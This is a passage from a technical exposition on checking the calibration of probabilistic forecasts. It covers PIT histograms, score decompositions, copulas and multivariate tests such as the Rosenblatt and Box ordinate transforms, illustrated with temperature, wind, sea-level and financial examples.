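Gneiting and colleagues also compared three methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind farm in the north-western United States, using 5,136 forecasts from 2003. The simplest method added each of its 19 most recent errors to the latest wind speed. Its histogram looked flat, but its 90% intervals averaged 7.5 metres per second in width and its CRPS was 1.20. A standard time-series model had a dome-shaped histogram but a better CRPS of 1.12. The best method, which also used wind measurements from two other sites, had a flat histogram, 90% intervals averaging 5.3 metres per second in width and a CRPS of 0.97. Choosing by histogram alone would have put the simplest method ahead of the time-series model.

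Choosing the sharpest forecaster can also mislead if a flat histogram is the only check of calibration. Gneiting and colleagues describe a construction in which the wrong forecasts are sharper than the ideal ones. Suppose, for example, that outcomes follow N(0, 16) on rough days and N(0, 1) on equally common calm days. On rough days, the forecaster issues an equal mixture of N(0, 16) and N(0, 4). On calm days, the forecaster issues the same mixture with every quantile halved. The pooled PIT values are exactly uniform, and the average forecast variance is 6.25, compared with 8.5 for the ideal forecasts. Choosing the sharpest forecaster with a flat histogram would therefore pick the wrong one. The CRPS, for which lower is better, still favours the ideal forecaster, with a value of 1.41 compared with 1.44.

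Hamill's forecaster is miscalibrated but scores much better than the climatological forecaster, who is not. To show how much miscalibration contributes to a score, Gneiting and Resin split the average score into three parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the score of the climatological forecast, here 0.798. Miscalibration is how much recalibrating the forecasts would improve the score, and discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than climatology. The climatological forecaster has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination. The ideal forecaster also has zero miscalibration but a discrimination of 0.234. The forecaster who reads the signal with the wrong sign has the same discrimination as the ideal forecaster but a miscalibration of 0.826.

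In practice, full recalibration would require many cases with the same forecast. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) therefore discusses basing the split on weaker notions of calibration. Resin and colleagues caution that the choice of notion affects the estimated miscalibration.

### Is the climatological forecast miscalibrated?

Gneiting and colleagues called it disconcerting that PIT histograms could not distinguish the ideal forecaster from the other three. But the climatological forecaster's histogram is correctly flat, because the forecast is auto-calibrated. Gneiting and Resin describe this forecast as ideal for someone with no information about the day. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) treats climatological and perfect forecasts as equally calibrated but different in sharpness. A farmer who knew nothing about μ could rely on the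 climatological probabilities, although a forecast based on better information would be more useful.

The unfocused forecaster's forecasts, by contrast, are wrong even for someone who knows only the forecast. When the forecast distribution is centred on 1, μ is either 0.5 or 1.5. Values of μ near zero are more common, so μ is 0.5 with probability 73%, and the outcome averages 0.77 instead of 1. The flat histogram is misleading here, which is why Knüppel and colleagues regard uniform PIT values as a consequence of auto-calibration rather than a kind of calibration in its own right.

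In *Evaluating density forecasts*, Mitchell and Wallis objected that the simulation is unrealistic for time-series forecasting. They offered an alternative example in which existing methods do distinguish the competing forecasts, and concluded that no separate criterion of sharpness is needed. Tsyplakov (2011) responded to the exchange with a more general framework in *Evaluating density forecasts: a comment*, and Resin and colleagues credit him with the concept of auto-calibration.

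The objection has some force, because the simulation draws a new signal every day, whereas real weather and economic conditions persist. Suppose the signals on successive days have a correlation of 0.8. The climatological forecaster's PIT values then have a correlation of about 0.38 from one day to the next, while the ideal forecaster's remain independent. With 1,000 days, chance would rarely produce a correlation above 0.06, so a check for independence would easily distinguish the two forecasters. At Stateline, the simplest method's PIT values were noticeably correlated two hours apart, which should not happen with ideal two-hour forecasts. But the same check would not detect the unfocused forecaster or Hamill's, because their errors change at random each day and leave their PIT values independent.

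## Why do checks on one variable at a time miss correlation errors?

Forecasters who predict many variables usually draw a PIT histogram or Q-Q plot for each variable, or a single plot for all of them together. Laajil, Zhalieva and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization* that most assessments of multivariate forecasts still cover only the marginal distributions. All of these plots can look perfect when the forecast has the wrong correlations, because PIT values are calculated without using the correlations.

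### Two flat histograms and a bad forecast of the total

Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the temperatures in Aldham and Birling, each with the forecast mean subtracted and then divided by the forecast standard deviation. Both are standard normal and their correlation is 0.8, but the forecaster treats them as independent. Each marginal forecast is correct, so both PIT histograms are flat.

With correlation ρ, the sum Y₁ + Y₂ has variance 2 + 2ρ and the difference Y₁ − Y₂ has variance 2 − 2ρ. The forecaster uses a variance of 2 for both, but the true variances are 3.6 and 0.4. The forecaster's 90% interval for each is −2.33 to 2.33, which is too narrow for the sum and much too wide for the difference.

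| Quantity | Forecast standard deviation | True standard deviation | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | PIT values in each outer tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldham | 1 | 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Birling | 1 | 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Sum | 1.41 | 1.90 | 78% | 17% |
| Difference | 1.41 | 0.63 | 99.98% | 0.2% |

Assuming too much correlation reverses the errors. If the towns were independent and the forecaster assumed a correlation of 0.8, the 90% intervals would contain the sum 97% of the time and the difference only 54%.

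A company that heats both towns would hold too little capacity in reserve if it treated their temperatures as independent. Suppose that demand in each town rises by 10 megawatts for every 1 °C drop in temperature, and that each temperature forecast has a standard deviation of 2 °C. Treating the towns as independent gives total demand a standard deviation of 28 megawatts, but the correct value is 38. To run short on only 1% of days, the company needs 88 megawatts in reserve above expected demand. Under the assumption of independence it would hold only 66, and would run short on about 4% of days.

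The error grows with the number of places. If every pair of ten towns had a correlation of 0.8 and the forecaster treated the towns as independent, the 90% interval for their total would contain only 43% of outcomes. Rainfall is not normally distributed, but the variance of a regional total depends on correlations in the same way, so a flood forecaster who ignores them will underestimate the chance of a very wet day across a river basin. Ignoring positive correlations also exaggerates the differences between places. Differences in air pressure drive the wind, so scenarios with unrelated pressures at neighbouring places imply winds that are far too strong.

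### Why the correlation drops out

The PIT value for Aldham is F₁(Y₁), where F₁ is the marginal distribution of the joint forecast H. To obtain F₁ from H, one removes the limit on Birling's temperature:

F₁(a) = H(a, ∞) = C(F₁(a), 1).

Every copula C satisfies C(u, 1) = u, so this equation holds whichever copula the forecaster chose. The same is true of each variable in a forecast of any number of variables.

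Two forecasters with the same marginal distributions therefore get the same PIT value for every variable in every case, so their histograms are identical, however large the archive. Their PIT Q-Q plots are also identical because they show the same values in sorted order. Their pooled Q-Q plots, which average the marginal distributions over the cases, match too. Separate plots for summer and winter would also match, since they only regroup the same values.

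The PIT values contain evidence about dependence only in how they are paired. In the example, each day has one normal score for Aldham and one for Birling. Over many days these scores have a correlation of 0.8, whereas the forecast implies zero. Separate histograms discard the information about which scores occurred on the same day.

*Copula Calibration* (Ziegel and Gneiting, 2013) shows that when the marginal forecasts are probabilistically calibrated, the remaining problem is to forecast the vector of PIT values with a copula. One forecaster in the paper's simulation has the right marginal distributions but makes the dependence between the two variables only 60% as strong as it should be. This error does not show up in the univariate histograms, which are based on 4,000 cases.

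The continuous ranked probability score has the same limitation. For a single variable, it uses only the marginal forecast distribution and the outcome, so averaging it over places cannot penalise wrong correlations. Developers often train machine-learned weather models to minimise such an average, and *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) warns that the resulting ensembles can be accurate at every point yet spatially inconsistent.

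A model trained on single-location scores alone can still produce consistent scenarios, however. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, trained a global model called FGN this way. Each step of an FGN scenario starts from 32 random numbers that affect the whole map, so the model can't easily vary one place independently of its neighbours. They report that FGN's joint structure was better than GenCast's in most of the cases they examined. FGN's design constrained the correlations, but checks on more than one location at a time were needed to show that they were good.

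### Shuffling the members

In an ensemble, the dependence between variables comes from which values belong to the same member. The rank of Aldham's outcome depends only on how many members forecast a lower value for Aldham, whatever they forecast for Birling. Shuffling the Birling values among the members can therefore change every scenario without changing any univariate rank.

The two five-member ensembles introduced at the start differ in this way. In both, four members are below 12 °C in Aldham and four are below 11 °C in Birling, so an outcome of 12 °C in Aldham and 11 °C in Birling has rank 5 in each town. But the total, 23 °C, has rank 5 in the first ensemble, where the same members are warm in both towns, and rank 6 in the second, where every member has a total of 19 °C.

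With M members, d variables and no repeated values, there are (M!)^(d−1) ways to combine the same values into scenarios. For two towns, this gives 120 possible ensembles with five members and about 3 × 10⁶⁴ with 50. All these ensembles have the same univariate rank histograms.

Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, used shuffling to measure how much a score depends on the joint structure of a forecast. They trained a diffusion model, a type of generative neural network, to forecast weekly sea level at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast. They tested 500-member ensembles from 184 starting dates, at lead times of 2, 4, 8 and 12 weeks. At individual stations, the model had a better continuous ranked probability score than random draws from past sea levels for the same week of the year. Its variogram score, which compares the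 forecast and observed differences between pairs of stations, was worse than that of the random draws at every lead time.

Shuffling the members separately at each station barely affected the energy score, a multivariate version of the continuous ranked probability score, but made the variogram score much worse. The model had therefore learned some of the dependence between stations, though not enough to beat the historical draws. The largest deficit was for Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, whose sea levels have a correlation of 0.98. Errors in the marginal distributions also affect the variogram score, so the poor result doesn't measure the dependence error alone.

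Howard and Barnes attribute the problem to learned models in general. In a simulated system with 40 variables, the gap between the two kinds of skill persisted even with the equivalent of 170 years of training data, but it was much smaller for an ensemble run with the system's true equations. This is good evidence that a lack of data was not the main cause. However, the results for FGN suggest that the problem depends on the model's design.

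### Correcting each variable, then restoring the order

Forecasting centres routinely post-process their ensembles, using statistics to correct bias and spread. Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, give an example of a forecast with 900 million variables, one for each combination of weather variable, grid point, height and lead time. Fitting a joint statistical model of that size is impractical, so forecasters usually correct each variable separately. This can flatten every univariate histogram while destroying the dependence between the variables.

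Ensemble copula coupling restores the dependence by taking it from the raw ensemble.

1. Correct the forecast of each variable separately, to get a predictive distribution F_j for variable j.
2. Take M evenly spaced quantiles of F_j, at probabilities 1/(M + 1), 2/(M + 1), ..., M/(M + 1).
3. Give the lowest quantile to the member that had the lowest raw value of that variable, the second lowest to the member with the second-lowest raw value, and so on.

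Suppose the corrected forecasts are normal, with means of 11 °C for Aldham and 10 °C for Birling and a standard deviation of 3 °C for both. The table shows the method applied to a raw ensemble that pairs the same ten temperatures as before in a third way.

| Member | Raw Aldham | Raw Birling | Corrected Aldham | Corrected Birling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 11.0 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
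| 3 | 13 | 12 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 11 | 10 | 12.3 | 11.3 |

The quantiles divide the scale into M + 1 intervals of equal probability, so the univariate rank histograms are flat if the corrected distributions are right. *Spatial postprocessing of ensemble forecasts for temperature using nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression* (2014) uses these quantiles for a similar reason. But plots of one variable would not show mistakes in the third step, which reorders the quantiles. If a programmer skipped this step and left the quantiles in ascending order, member 1 would be the coldest in every town and member 5 the warmest, which is perfect dependence. Putting the quantiles in random order would remove the dependence on average.

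The Schaake shuffle takes the order of the members from past observations instead. In *The Schaake shuffle*, Clark, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2004) produced 100-member forecasts of rainfall and temperature up to 14 days ahead for stations in and around four American river basins. They used a regression for each station and added random errors to create the members. Before the shuffle, correlations between stations were considerably too low in the first few days and close to zero at longer lead times.

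They then picked 100 past days from a similar time of year and matched each one to an ensemble member. If a past day had the third-lowest temperature of the 100 at some station, its member received the third-lowest forecast value there. Using the same 100 days for every station, variable and lead time almost entirely recovered the observed correlations between places and between variables, and the persistence from day to day.

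Ensemble copula coupling assumes that the weather model gets the dependence right, which *Combining low-dimensional ensemble postprocessing with reordering methods* (2015) calls "surely not valid each and every day". The standard Schaake shuffle doesn't use the current forecast to choose its past days, so it may apply the correlations of calm weather to a storm. Clark and colleagues suggested choosing past days that resemble the forecast weather, an idea that *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* (2015) implements. The Schaake shuffle can also produce an ensemble of any size if the historical record is long enough, whereas ensemble copula coupling is limited to the size of the raw ensemble.

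Both methods remain standard benchmarks, for example in *A Composite-Loss Graph Neural Network for the Multivariate Post-Processing* (2025), and *COBASE* (2025) adds a newer shuffling method. A forecaster can't use univariate plots to choose among methods that differ only in how they arrange the same corrected values.

A multivariate score can show whether the order matters. Schefzik and colleagues used the energy score (lower is better) to evaluate a year of two-day forecasts for Berlin, Frankfurt and Hamburg jointly.

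| Forecast | Temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 2.342 | 1.478 |
| Each city corrected separately | 1.929 | 1.473 |
| Ensemble copula coupling | 1.927 | 1.428 |

For temperature, the separate corrections account for almost all of the improvement. The cities are roughly 250 to 400 km apart, and Schefzik and colleagues consider the correlations between temperature errors negligible at that distance. Pressure errors are correlated over longer distances, so the order of the values matters more for pressure. A version of ensemble copula coupling that reorders random draws instead of evenly spaced quantiles scored 1.454 for pressure, so part of the gain came from using evenly spaced quantiles. Since the energy score responds only weakly to dependence, these small differences may also understate the benefit of reordering.

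### Pooling different variables

A single histogram of the PIT values of all variables is an average of the separate histograms, so it can't reveal wrong correlations either. It can also hide errors that the separate histograms would show. If the Aldham forecast has 0.8 times the right spread and the Birling forecast has 1.25 times, the pooled histogram is nearly flat, just as it was when one variable had these two errors in different cases. But errors that differ between variables are much easier to find than errors that differ between cases, because the analyst knows which variable each PIT value came from.

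Pooling helps by providing more cases, though they carry less information than the same number of independent cases would. The correlation in the forecast does not affect the pooled histogram, but the correlation between the outcomes affects how much the bars vary by chance. In the example with correlation 0.8, the PIT values of the two towns have a correlation of 0.79. 1,000 independent days give 2,000 PIT values, but their average varies as much as the average of about 1,120 independent ones. A test for bias that assumed 2,000 independent values would reject calibrated forecasts 14% of the time instead of 5%.

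*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) raises the same problem for expert judgement, where analysts pool one expert's answers about many quantities. If those quantities share a common cause, the usual chi-squared limits are wrong even for an ideal expert.

### Putting the whole vector into its own distribution function

An alternative value calculated from the whole vector, H(Y), is generally not uniform even for a perfect forecast, as Knüppel and colleagues warned. H(Y) is the forecast probability that every variable is at or below its outcome.

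If the two towns are independent and the forecast is right, H(Y) is the product of two independent uniform numbers, U₁ and U₂. When U₁ is at most w, the product is certain to be at most w. When U₁ has a larger value u, the product is at most w with probability w/u. Adding up over all values of U₁ gives

P(H(Y) ≤ w) = w + ∫ (w/u) du = w − w ln w,

where the integral runs from w to 1. For w = 0.1, the result is 0.33. A perfect forecast therefore puts 33% of cases in the lowest tenth of the histogram, which an analyst expecting a flat histogram would take for a serious error.

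The imbalance grows with the number of variables. When the variables are independent, the lowest tenth holds 60% of cases for three variables and 92% for five. *Hierarchical Kendall copulas* (2012) plots this increase for independent variables and for one family of dependent ones.

H(Y) has an excess of low values because the probability that both towns' temperatures are at or below their outcomes can't exceed the probability for either town alone. H(Y) is therefore never larger than either town's PIT value. If those PIT values are uniform, H(Y) can be uniform only if it always equals both of them, which requires the two temperatures to rise and fall together perfectly.

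The distribution of H(Y) under a perfect forecast is called the Kendall distribution. It depends only on the copula, because H(Y) equals C(U₁, U₂) (*A framework for measuring dependence between random vectors*, 2018). Genest and Rivest (2001) give a general formula for two variables in *On the multivariate probability integral transformation*. If one temperature always rises as the other falls, H(Y) is zero in every case. For a perfect forecast, the average of H(Y) is (1 + τ)/4, where τ is Kendall's tau, a measure of how often two cases are in the same order for both variables. This average is 0.25 when the two towns' temperatures are independent and 0.40 for normal variables with a correlation of 0.8.

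In the running example, the forecaster who wrongly assumes independence gets an average H(Y) of 0.32. A uniform variable would average 0.5, so the histograms of both the right and the wrong forecast lean towards low values. Only comparing 0.32 with the 0.25 implied by the forecaster's own copula reveals the error. The copula PIT of Ziegel and Gneiting makes this kind of comparison for the whole distribution.

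## How can a joint forecast be tested when its density is known?

A joint density gives the relative likelihood of every combination of outcomes. When a forecaster can write it down as a formula, either of two transformations can turn each outcome into one or more PIT values that are uniform if the forecast is correct, whatever the copula. The Rosenblatt transform computes a PIT value for each variable in turn, conditional on the variables before it. The Box ordinate transform computes the forecast probability of all points whose density is no higher than the outcome's.

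### One variable at a time, given the others

Rosenblatt defined the first transformation for any continuous joint distribution. It works as follows.

1. Calculate the PIT value of the first variable from its marginal distribution, Z₁ = F₁(Y₁).
2. Find the forecast distribution of the second variable given the observed value of the first, and evaluate it at the second outcome. This gives the conditional PIT value Z₂.
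3. Continue in the same way, conditioning each variable on all the earlier outcomes.

If the forecast is correct, the results are independent uniform numbers. Z₂ is uniform whatever value Y₁ takes, because it is computed from the correct conditional distribution. Knowing Z₁ therefore gives no information about Z₂. The same argument applies to each later variable.

For two standardised normal variables with forecast correlation ρ, the second conditional normal score is

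(Y₂ − ρY₁)/√(1 − ρ²).

Suppose the forecast means are 10 °C for Aldham and 9 °C for Birling, both standard deviations are 2 °C, and the forecast correlation is 0.8. The outcomes are 12 °C in Aldham and 9 °C in Birling. Birling's outcome is at the median of its own forecast. But given 12 °C in Aldham, the forecast for Birling has mean 10.6 °C and standard deviation 1.2 °C, so 9 °C is unusually low, with a conditional PIT value of 0.09.

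### When the stacked histogram is flat

Diebold, Hahn and Tay (1998), in *Real-Time Multivariate Density Forecast Evaluation and Calibration*, introduced the transformation to forecast evaluation. They examined the conditional PIT values of each variable separately and also stacked them into one long series, which should also be uniform and independent.

A histogram of the stacked values can miss a large error. In the earlier example, the forecaster ignores a correlation of 0.8, so conditioning does not change the forecast for Birling, and Z₂ is Birling's ordinary PIT value. The stacked histogram is therefore flat, and the error is visible only when each Z₁ is paired with its Z₂.

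The opposite mistake is to assume a correlation of 0.8 when the towns are independent. The second score, (Y₂ − 0.8Y₁)/0.6, then has variance 1.64/0.36 = 4.56 and standard deviation 2.13. Its histogram is strongly U-shaped, with 27% of cases in each outer tenth. Stacking these values with Aldham's uniform ones reduces that share to 19%, but the U shape is still easy to see.

In general, if the true correlation is r, the second score has variance

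(1 − 2ρr + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²).

This equals 1 only when ρ = r or ρ = 0. Independence is therefore the only wrong correlation that leaves both histograms flat, and forecasters assume it when they model each variable separately. Ko and Park (2013) report in *Multivariate density forecast evaluation* that methods based on stacked values lack power when the variables are correlated.

A scatter plot of Z₂ against Z₁ shows the dependence. Rosenblatt suggested dividing the square of possible pairs into equal cells and applying a chi-squared test. With two divisions per variable, each of the four cells should hold 25% of cases. In the example where the forecaster ignores a correlation of 0.8, the two cells where both values are low or both are high hold 40% each, and the other two hold 10% each. The method is hard to use with many variables or fine divisions, because ten divisions for each of five variables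 make 100,000 cells.

### Exchange rates every half hour

Diebold and colleagues applied their method to half-hourly changes in the dollar's exchange rates with the German mark and the Japanese yen during 1996. The forecasts were bivariate normal and used JP Morgan's RiskMetrics method. It updates each variance by giving weight λ to the previous estimate and 1 − λ to the latest squared return, and updates the covariance in the same way.

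With the usual λ of 0.95, the squares of the PIT values were correlated over time, which suggested that the forecasts adapted too slowly to changes in volatility. Lowering λ to 0.83 removed most of this correlation, but the histograms still clearly showed that the normal distribution had the wrong shape.

If the PIT values are independent over time and have the same joint density q in every period, multiplying the forecast density by q gives the true density. This corrects the dependence between variables as well as the marginal distributions. Using PIT values from the first half of the year to correct forecasts for the second half made the histograms much flatter.

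### Multiplying the PIT values

Another way to find dependence between PIT values is to combine those from the same case before drawing a histogram. Clements and Smith proposed multiplying them. De Gooijer (2006), in *Power of the Neyman Smooth Test for Evaluating Multivariate Forecast Densities*, notes that for two variables, a correct forecast gives the product the distribution x − x ln x, the same as H(Y) for independent towns. Applying this formula to each product then gives a uniform value. Clements and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating multivariate forecast densities*, found that an earlier method had little power against wrong correlations, and described tests that do better, including one that uses the ratio of the two PIT values.

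De Gooijer simulated forecasters who wrongly assumed independence, and found the product more powerful at detecting this error when the true correlation was negative and the ratio more powerful when it was positive. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and the ratio into a difference, so the two behave much like the total and the difference of the towns' temperatures in the earlier example, where ignoring a positive correlation distorts the forecast spread of the difference more than that of the total.

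Ko and Park subtract a half from each PIT value before multiplying, because an analyst seldom knows in advance whether the forecast correlation is too high or too low. With two variables, the average of this centred product is zero for a correct forecast, positive if the PIT values move together, and negative if they move in opposite directions. If the forecaster ignores a correlation of 0.8, the average is 0.066. Under a correct forecast, the average of 50 independent cases would have a standard deviation of only 0.012, so even a short archive would reveal the error. Dovern and Manner (2016), in *Order Invariant Evaluation of Multivariate Density Forecasts*, derive the distributions of both products for any number of variables.

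### Choosing a convenient order

The Rosenblatt transform depends on which variable comes first. In the example with 12 °C in Aldham and 9 °C in Birling, the two orders give quite different values.

| Order | PIT values | Normal scores | Sum of squared scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldham, then Birling | 0.84, 0.09 | 1.00, −1.33 | 2.78 |
| Birling, then Aldham | 0.50, 0.95 | 0.00, 1.67 | 2.78 |

Towns and share prices have no natural order, unlike successive days. There are d! ways to order d variables, which is 120 for five variables and about 3.6 million for ten. Rosenblatt foresaw the suspicion that an experimenter might try every order and keep the one that gave the desired result, though he thought the same could happen whenever several tests are available. Diebold and colleagues saw the many orders as a wealth of information, which is reasonable for two exchange rates because an analyst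 can show every histogram.

Dovern and Manner (2020), in *Order-invariant tests for proper calibration of multivariate density forecasts*, measured how much a dishonest analyst could change test results by choosing the order of the variables. They simulated 100 correct forecasts at a time and tested them at the 5% level. Picking the least favourable order raised the rejection rate to about 10% with two variables. With six variables, the rate exceeded 50% for the stacked values and both products, reaching almost 100% for the centred product. Picking the most favourable order reduced the rate to nearly zero. When the forecasts were wrong, an analyst could also choose orders in which the two product tests almost never rejected them.

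### Statistics that don't depend on the order

In the table, the sum of squared scores is the same for both orders. Dovern and Manner prove that this always happens when the forecast distribution is normal. For a correct forecast, the scores are independent standard normal variables, so their sum of squares has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom.

For other distributions the sum can change with the order, so they propose two alternatives. One adds the squared scores of every variable given every possible subset of the others. This takes d × 2^(d−1) terms, which is 4 for two variables, 80 for five and over 10 million for 20. The other uses only the score of each variable given all the rest, which takes d terms.

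The terms of these sums are not independent, so the chi-squared distribution no longer applies. For a normal forecast, Dovern and Manner give a formula for the distribution. Otherwise, the analyst draws many scenarios from the forecast, calculates the sum for each, and finds the share of scenarios whose sum is below that of the actual outcome. This share is a PIT value, and if the forecasts are calibrated, these values should be uniformly distributed.

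The methods were compared in simulations where the forecaster assumed normal variables with variance 1 and correlations of 0.5. The table gives the percentage of wrong forecasts that each test rejected at the 5% level with 200 cases.

| Truth | Variables | Stacked | Product | Centred product | Squares, one order | Squares, all subsets | Squares, given the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1.1 | 2 | 56 | 34 | 36 | 60 | 58 | 48 |
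| Standard deviation 1.1 | 6 | 96 | 53 | 60 | 98 | 97 | 95 |
| Correlation 0.4 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 24 | 11 | 11 | 24 |
| Correlation 0.4 | 6 | 71 | 19 | 33 | 76 | 86 | 92 |
| Heavy tails (t, 8 degrees of freedom) | 2 | 30 | 17 | 22 | 54 | 55 | 44 |
| Heavy tails (t, 8 degrees of freedom) | 6 | 75 | 34 | 62 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Conditioning each variable on all the others works best for detecting a wrong correlation because every term then depends on the correlation, whereas the first term of the one-order sum never does. Dovern and Manner write that their statistics consistently detect wrong correlations better than the older ones, but with two variables the centred product did equally well. The stacked values also did better than they are usually thought to, because the forecaster assumed a correlation of 0.5. If the forecaster had assumed independence, the histogram of the stacked values would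 have been flat.

These figures assume that the forecaster knows the model's parameters. When Dovern and Manner estimated the parameters and left out some of the dynamics, the unadjusted tests rejected forecasts with the right distribution 9% to 30% of the time. Adjusting the tests brought the rate back to about 5% with 200 cases. But with only 50 cases, the adjusted order-invariant tests detected heavy tails less than 3% of the time, so passing them would be very weak evidence that a forecast is calibrated.

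### Five stock markets and 120 orders

Dovern and Manner tested forecasts of weekly returns on the American, Japanese, British, Australian and German stock markets in eight four-year periods from 1987 to 2018. They compared three models whose variances and correlations change over time. The first assumes normal shocks, the second allows heavier tails, and the third also allows skewness.

The order chosen often determined the result. For the heavy-tailed model in 2011–2014, the p-value ranged from 0.001 to 0.82 for the stacked values and from 0.005 to 0.999 for the product. For the normal model in 1987–1990, the p-value of the centred product ranged from below 0.001 to 0.99.

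The order-invariant tests ranked the models more clearly. With a Bonferroni correction for eight periods, the all-subsets test rejected the normal model in seven, the skewed model in three and the heavy-tailed model in one, so the most flexible model was not the best calibrated.

Dovern and Manner's second application used 141 forecasts of American unemployment, inflation and the three-month Treasury bill rate, from a Bayesian vector autoregression whose parameters change over time. One quarter ahead, the order-invariant tests gave p-values of 0.22 and 0.16. When they replaced the forecast with a normal distribution that had the same means and covariances, the p-values fell to 0.001 or less. The forecast's calibration therefore depended on features of the distribution beyond its means and covariances.

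They conclude that the original forecasts are well calibrated. But at four quarters ahead, the product test rejected the forecasts in five of the six possible orders, while the order-invariant tests gave p-values of 0.74 and 0.69. The product test was the weakest in most of the simulations, so these rejections are hard to dismiss as the result of a convenient order.

### How unlikely was the outcome?

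The Box ordinate transform needs no order at all. If f is the forecast density, Y the outcome and X a random draw from the forecast, the transform is

B = P(f(X) ≤ f(Y)).

B is the forecast probability of a result whose density is no higher than f(Y), the forecast density at the observed outcome Y. Since f(Y) is a single number with a known distribution under the forecast, B is uniform if the forecast is correct. Low values mean that the outcome fell in a low-density region of the forecast distribution. Some papers use 1 − B instead, which reverses the histogram.

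For a normal forecast with mean vector m and covariance matrix Σ, the density depends only on the squared Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (Y − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (Y − m).

D² is the squared distance from the forecast mean, adjusted for the spread of each variable and the correlations between them. It equals the sum of squared conditional scores, so it has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom if the forecast is correct. B is the probability under that distribution of a value at least as large as D². For two variables, this is exp(−D²/2). The temperatures of 12 °C and 9 °C have D² = 2.78 and B = 0.25, so they were not especially surprising overall.

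A chi-squared Q-Q plot shows the same information without bins. The analyst sorts the n values of D² and plots the i-th smallest against the chi-squared quantile at probability (i − 0.5)/n. For two variables, the quantile at probability p is −2 ln(1 − p). The points of a correct forecast lie near the diagonal. If every forecast standard deviation is half what it should be, the points follow a line with slope 4, because D² is a squared distance.

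When the forecaster ignores a correlation of 0.8, the average of D² is still 2, the correct value, but its median is about 1.1 instead of 1.4 and its 99th percentile is about 12.1 instead of 9.2. The Q-Q plot therefore starts below the diagonal and ends above it. The histogram of B is a shallow U, with 12% of cases in the lowest tenth and 15% in the highest. If the forecaster instead assumes a correlation of 0.8 between independent towns, 37% of cases fall in the lowest tenth.

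Ishida (2005), in *Scanning Multivariate Conditional Densities with Probability Integral Transforms*, compared the Box transform with PIT values of weighted sums of two normal variables. The Box transform had high power when the forecast correlation was close to 1 or −1, but less power than the best weighted sum as the correlation approached zero. When the forecast correlation was positive, the best weighted sum was the difference between the variables. However, the Box transform can detect a bias that is the same for both variables, which cancels out in the difference.

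Knüppel and colleagues applied the same uniformity test to the Box transform and to the Dovern and Manner statistic that conditions each variable on all the others. With two variables and 200 cases, the Box transform detected 51% of the time that the variance was slightly too small, compared with 44% for the other statistic. When the error was a correlation of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the Box transform detected it 8% of the time and the other statistic 17%.

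They also used the Box transform to check forecasts of American growth, inflation and interest rates for the current quarter, from 1965 to 2019. The p-value was 53% for a model with changing parameters and below 0.01% for a version with constant parameters. Plotting the transformed values over time showed that the constant version failed because it understated uncertainty before the mid-1980s and mostly overstated it in the calmer decades that followed.

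### Too much spread and too much correlation

Errors can cancel in the Mahalanobis distance even within a single forecast. Suppose two outcomes are independent with variance 1, but the forecaster gives both a variance of 1.5625 and a correlation of 0.6. The forecast variance of (Y₁ + Y₂)/√2 is then 1.5625 × 1.6 = 2.5, and that of (Y₁ − Y₂)/√2 is 1.5625 × 0.4 = 0.625. Both combinations really have variance 1, so

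D² = A²/2.5 + B₁²/0.625 = 0.4A² + 1.6B₁²,

where A and B₁ are independent standard normal variables. The average of D² is 0.4 + 1.6 = 2, exactly as for a correct forecast. Its variance is 2 × (0.4² + 1.6²) = 5.44 instead of 4.

Comparing the average distance with its expected value would therefore miss the error. The histogram of the Box transform is not quite flat, with 11% of cases in the lowest tenth and 12% in the highest, but a few hundred cases would be too few to detect this reliably. Separate PIT histograms would show the error much more clearly. Each is dome-shaped, with only 5.5% of cases in each outer tenth, because the forecast standard deviations are 25% too large.

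Baran and Leutbecher (2025), in *Fair Box ordinate transform for forecasts following a multivariate Gaussian law*, found similar cancellations in three dimensions. The histogram was nearly flat when both the variances and the correlations were too high, and also when some correlations were too high and others too low. They recommend also checking each variable alone, which exposes the first error, and checking smaller groups of variables, which is needed to expose the second.

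### Correcting for a small ensemble

An ensemble has no density, but an analyst can fit a normal distribution to its members and apply the Box transform to that. The fitted covariance matrix is too small in some directions by chance, and dividing by it exaggerates the distance of the outcome. If M members and the outcome all come from the same d-dimensional normal distribution, the average of D² is

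d(M² − 1)/[M(M − d − 2)]

instead of d. For three variables and ten members, this is 5.9 instead of 3. For 30 variables and 50 members, it is 83 instead of 30. A perfect ensemble therefore looks far too narrow.

Baran and Leutbecher derive a "fair" version that removes this effect. They multiply D² by

M(M − d)/[d(M² − 1)]

and compare the result with an F distribution with d and M − d degrees of freedom, in place of the chi-squared distribution. The F distribution allows for the uncertainty in the fitted mean and covariance, so the transform is exactly uniform for a calibrated normal ensemble of any size above d.

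In simulations of calibrated ensembles with 30 variables and 50 members, the uncorrected transform put almost every case in the lowest bin, while the fair version produced a flat histogram. An earlier remedy by Wilks includes the outcome when fitting the distribution. In tests on 10,000 forecasts, this remedy needed about 300 members for up to five variables and about 1,000 for ten.

They also tried the fair version on ECMWF forecasts for the northern mid-latitudes in autumn 2023. When they used one member as the truth, so that the ensemble was perfect by construction, the histogram for two-day forecasts of the two components of high-altitude wind was almost perfectly flat, even with eight members. For ten-day forecasts of wind at six heights (12 variables), the histogram was U-shaped. Those forecasts were far from normally distributed, so a U shape there doesn't indicate miscalibration.

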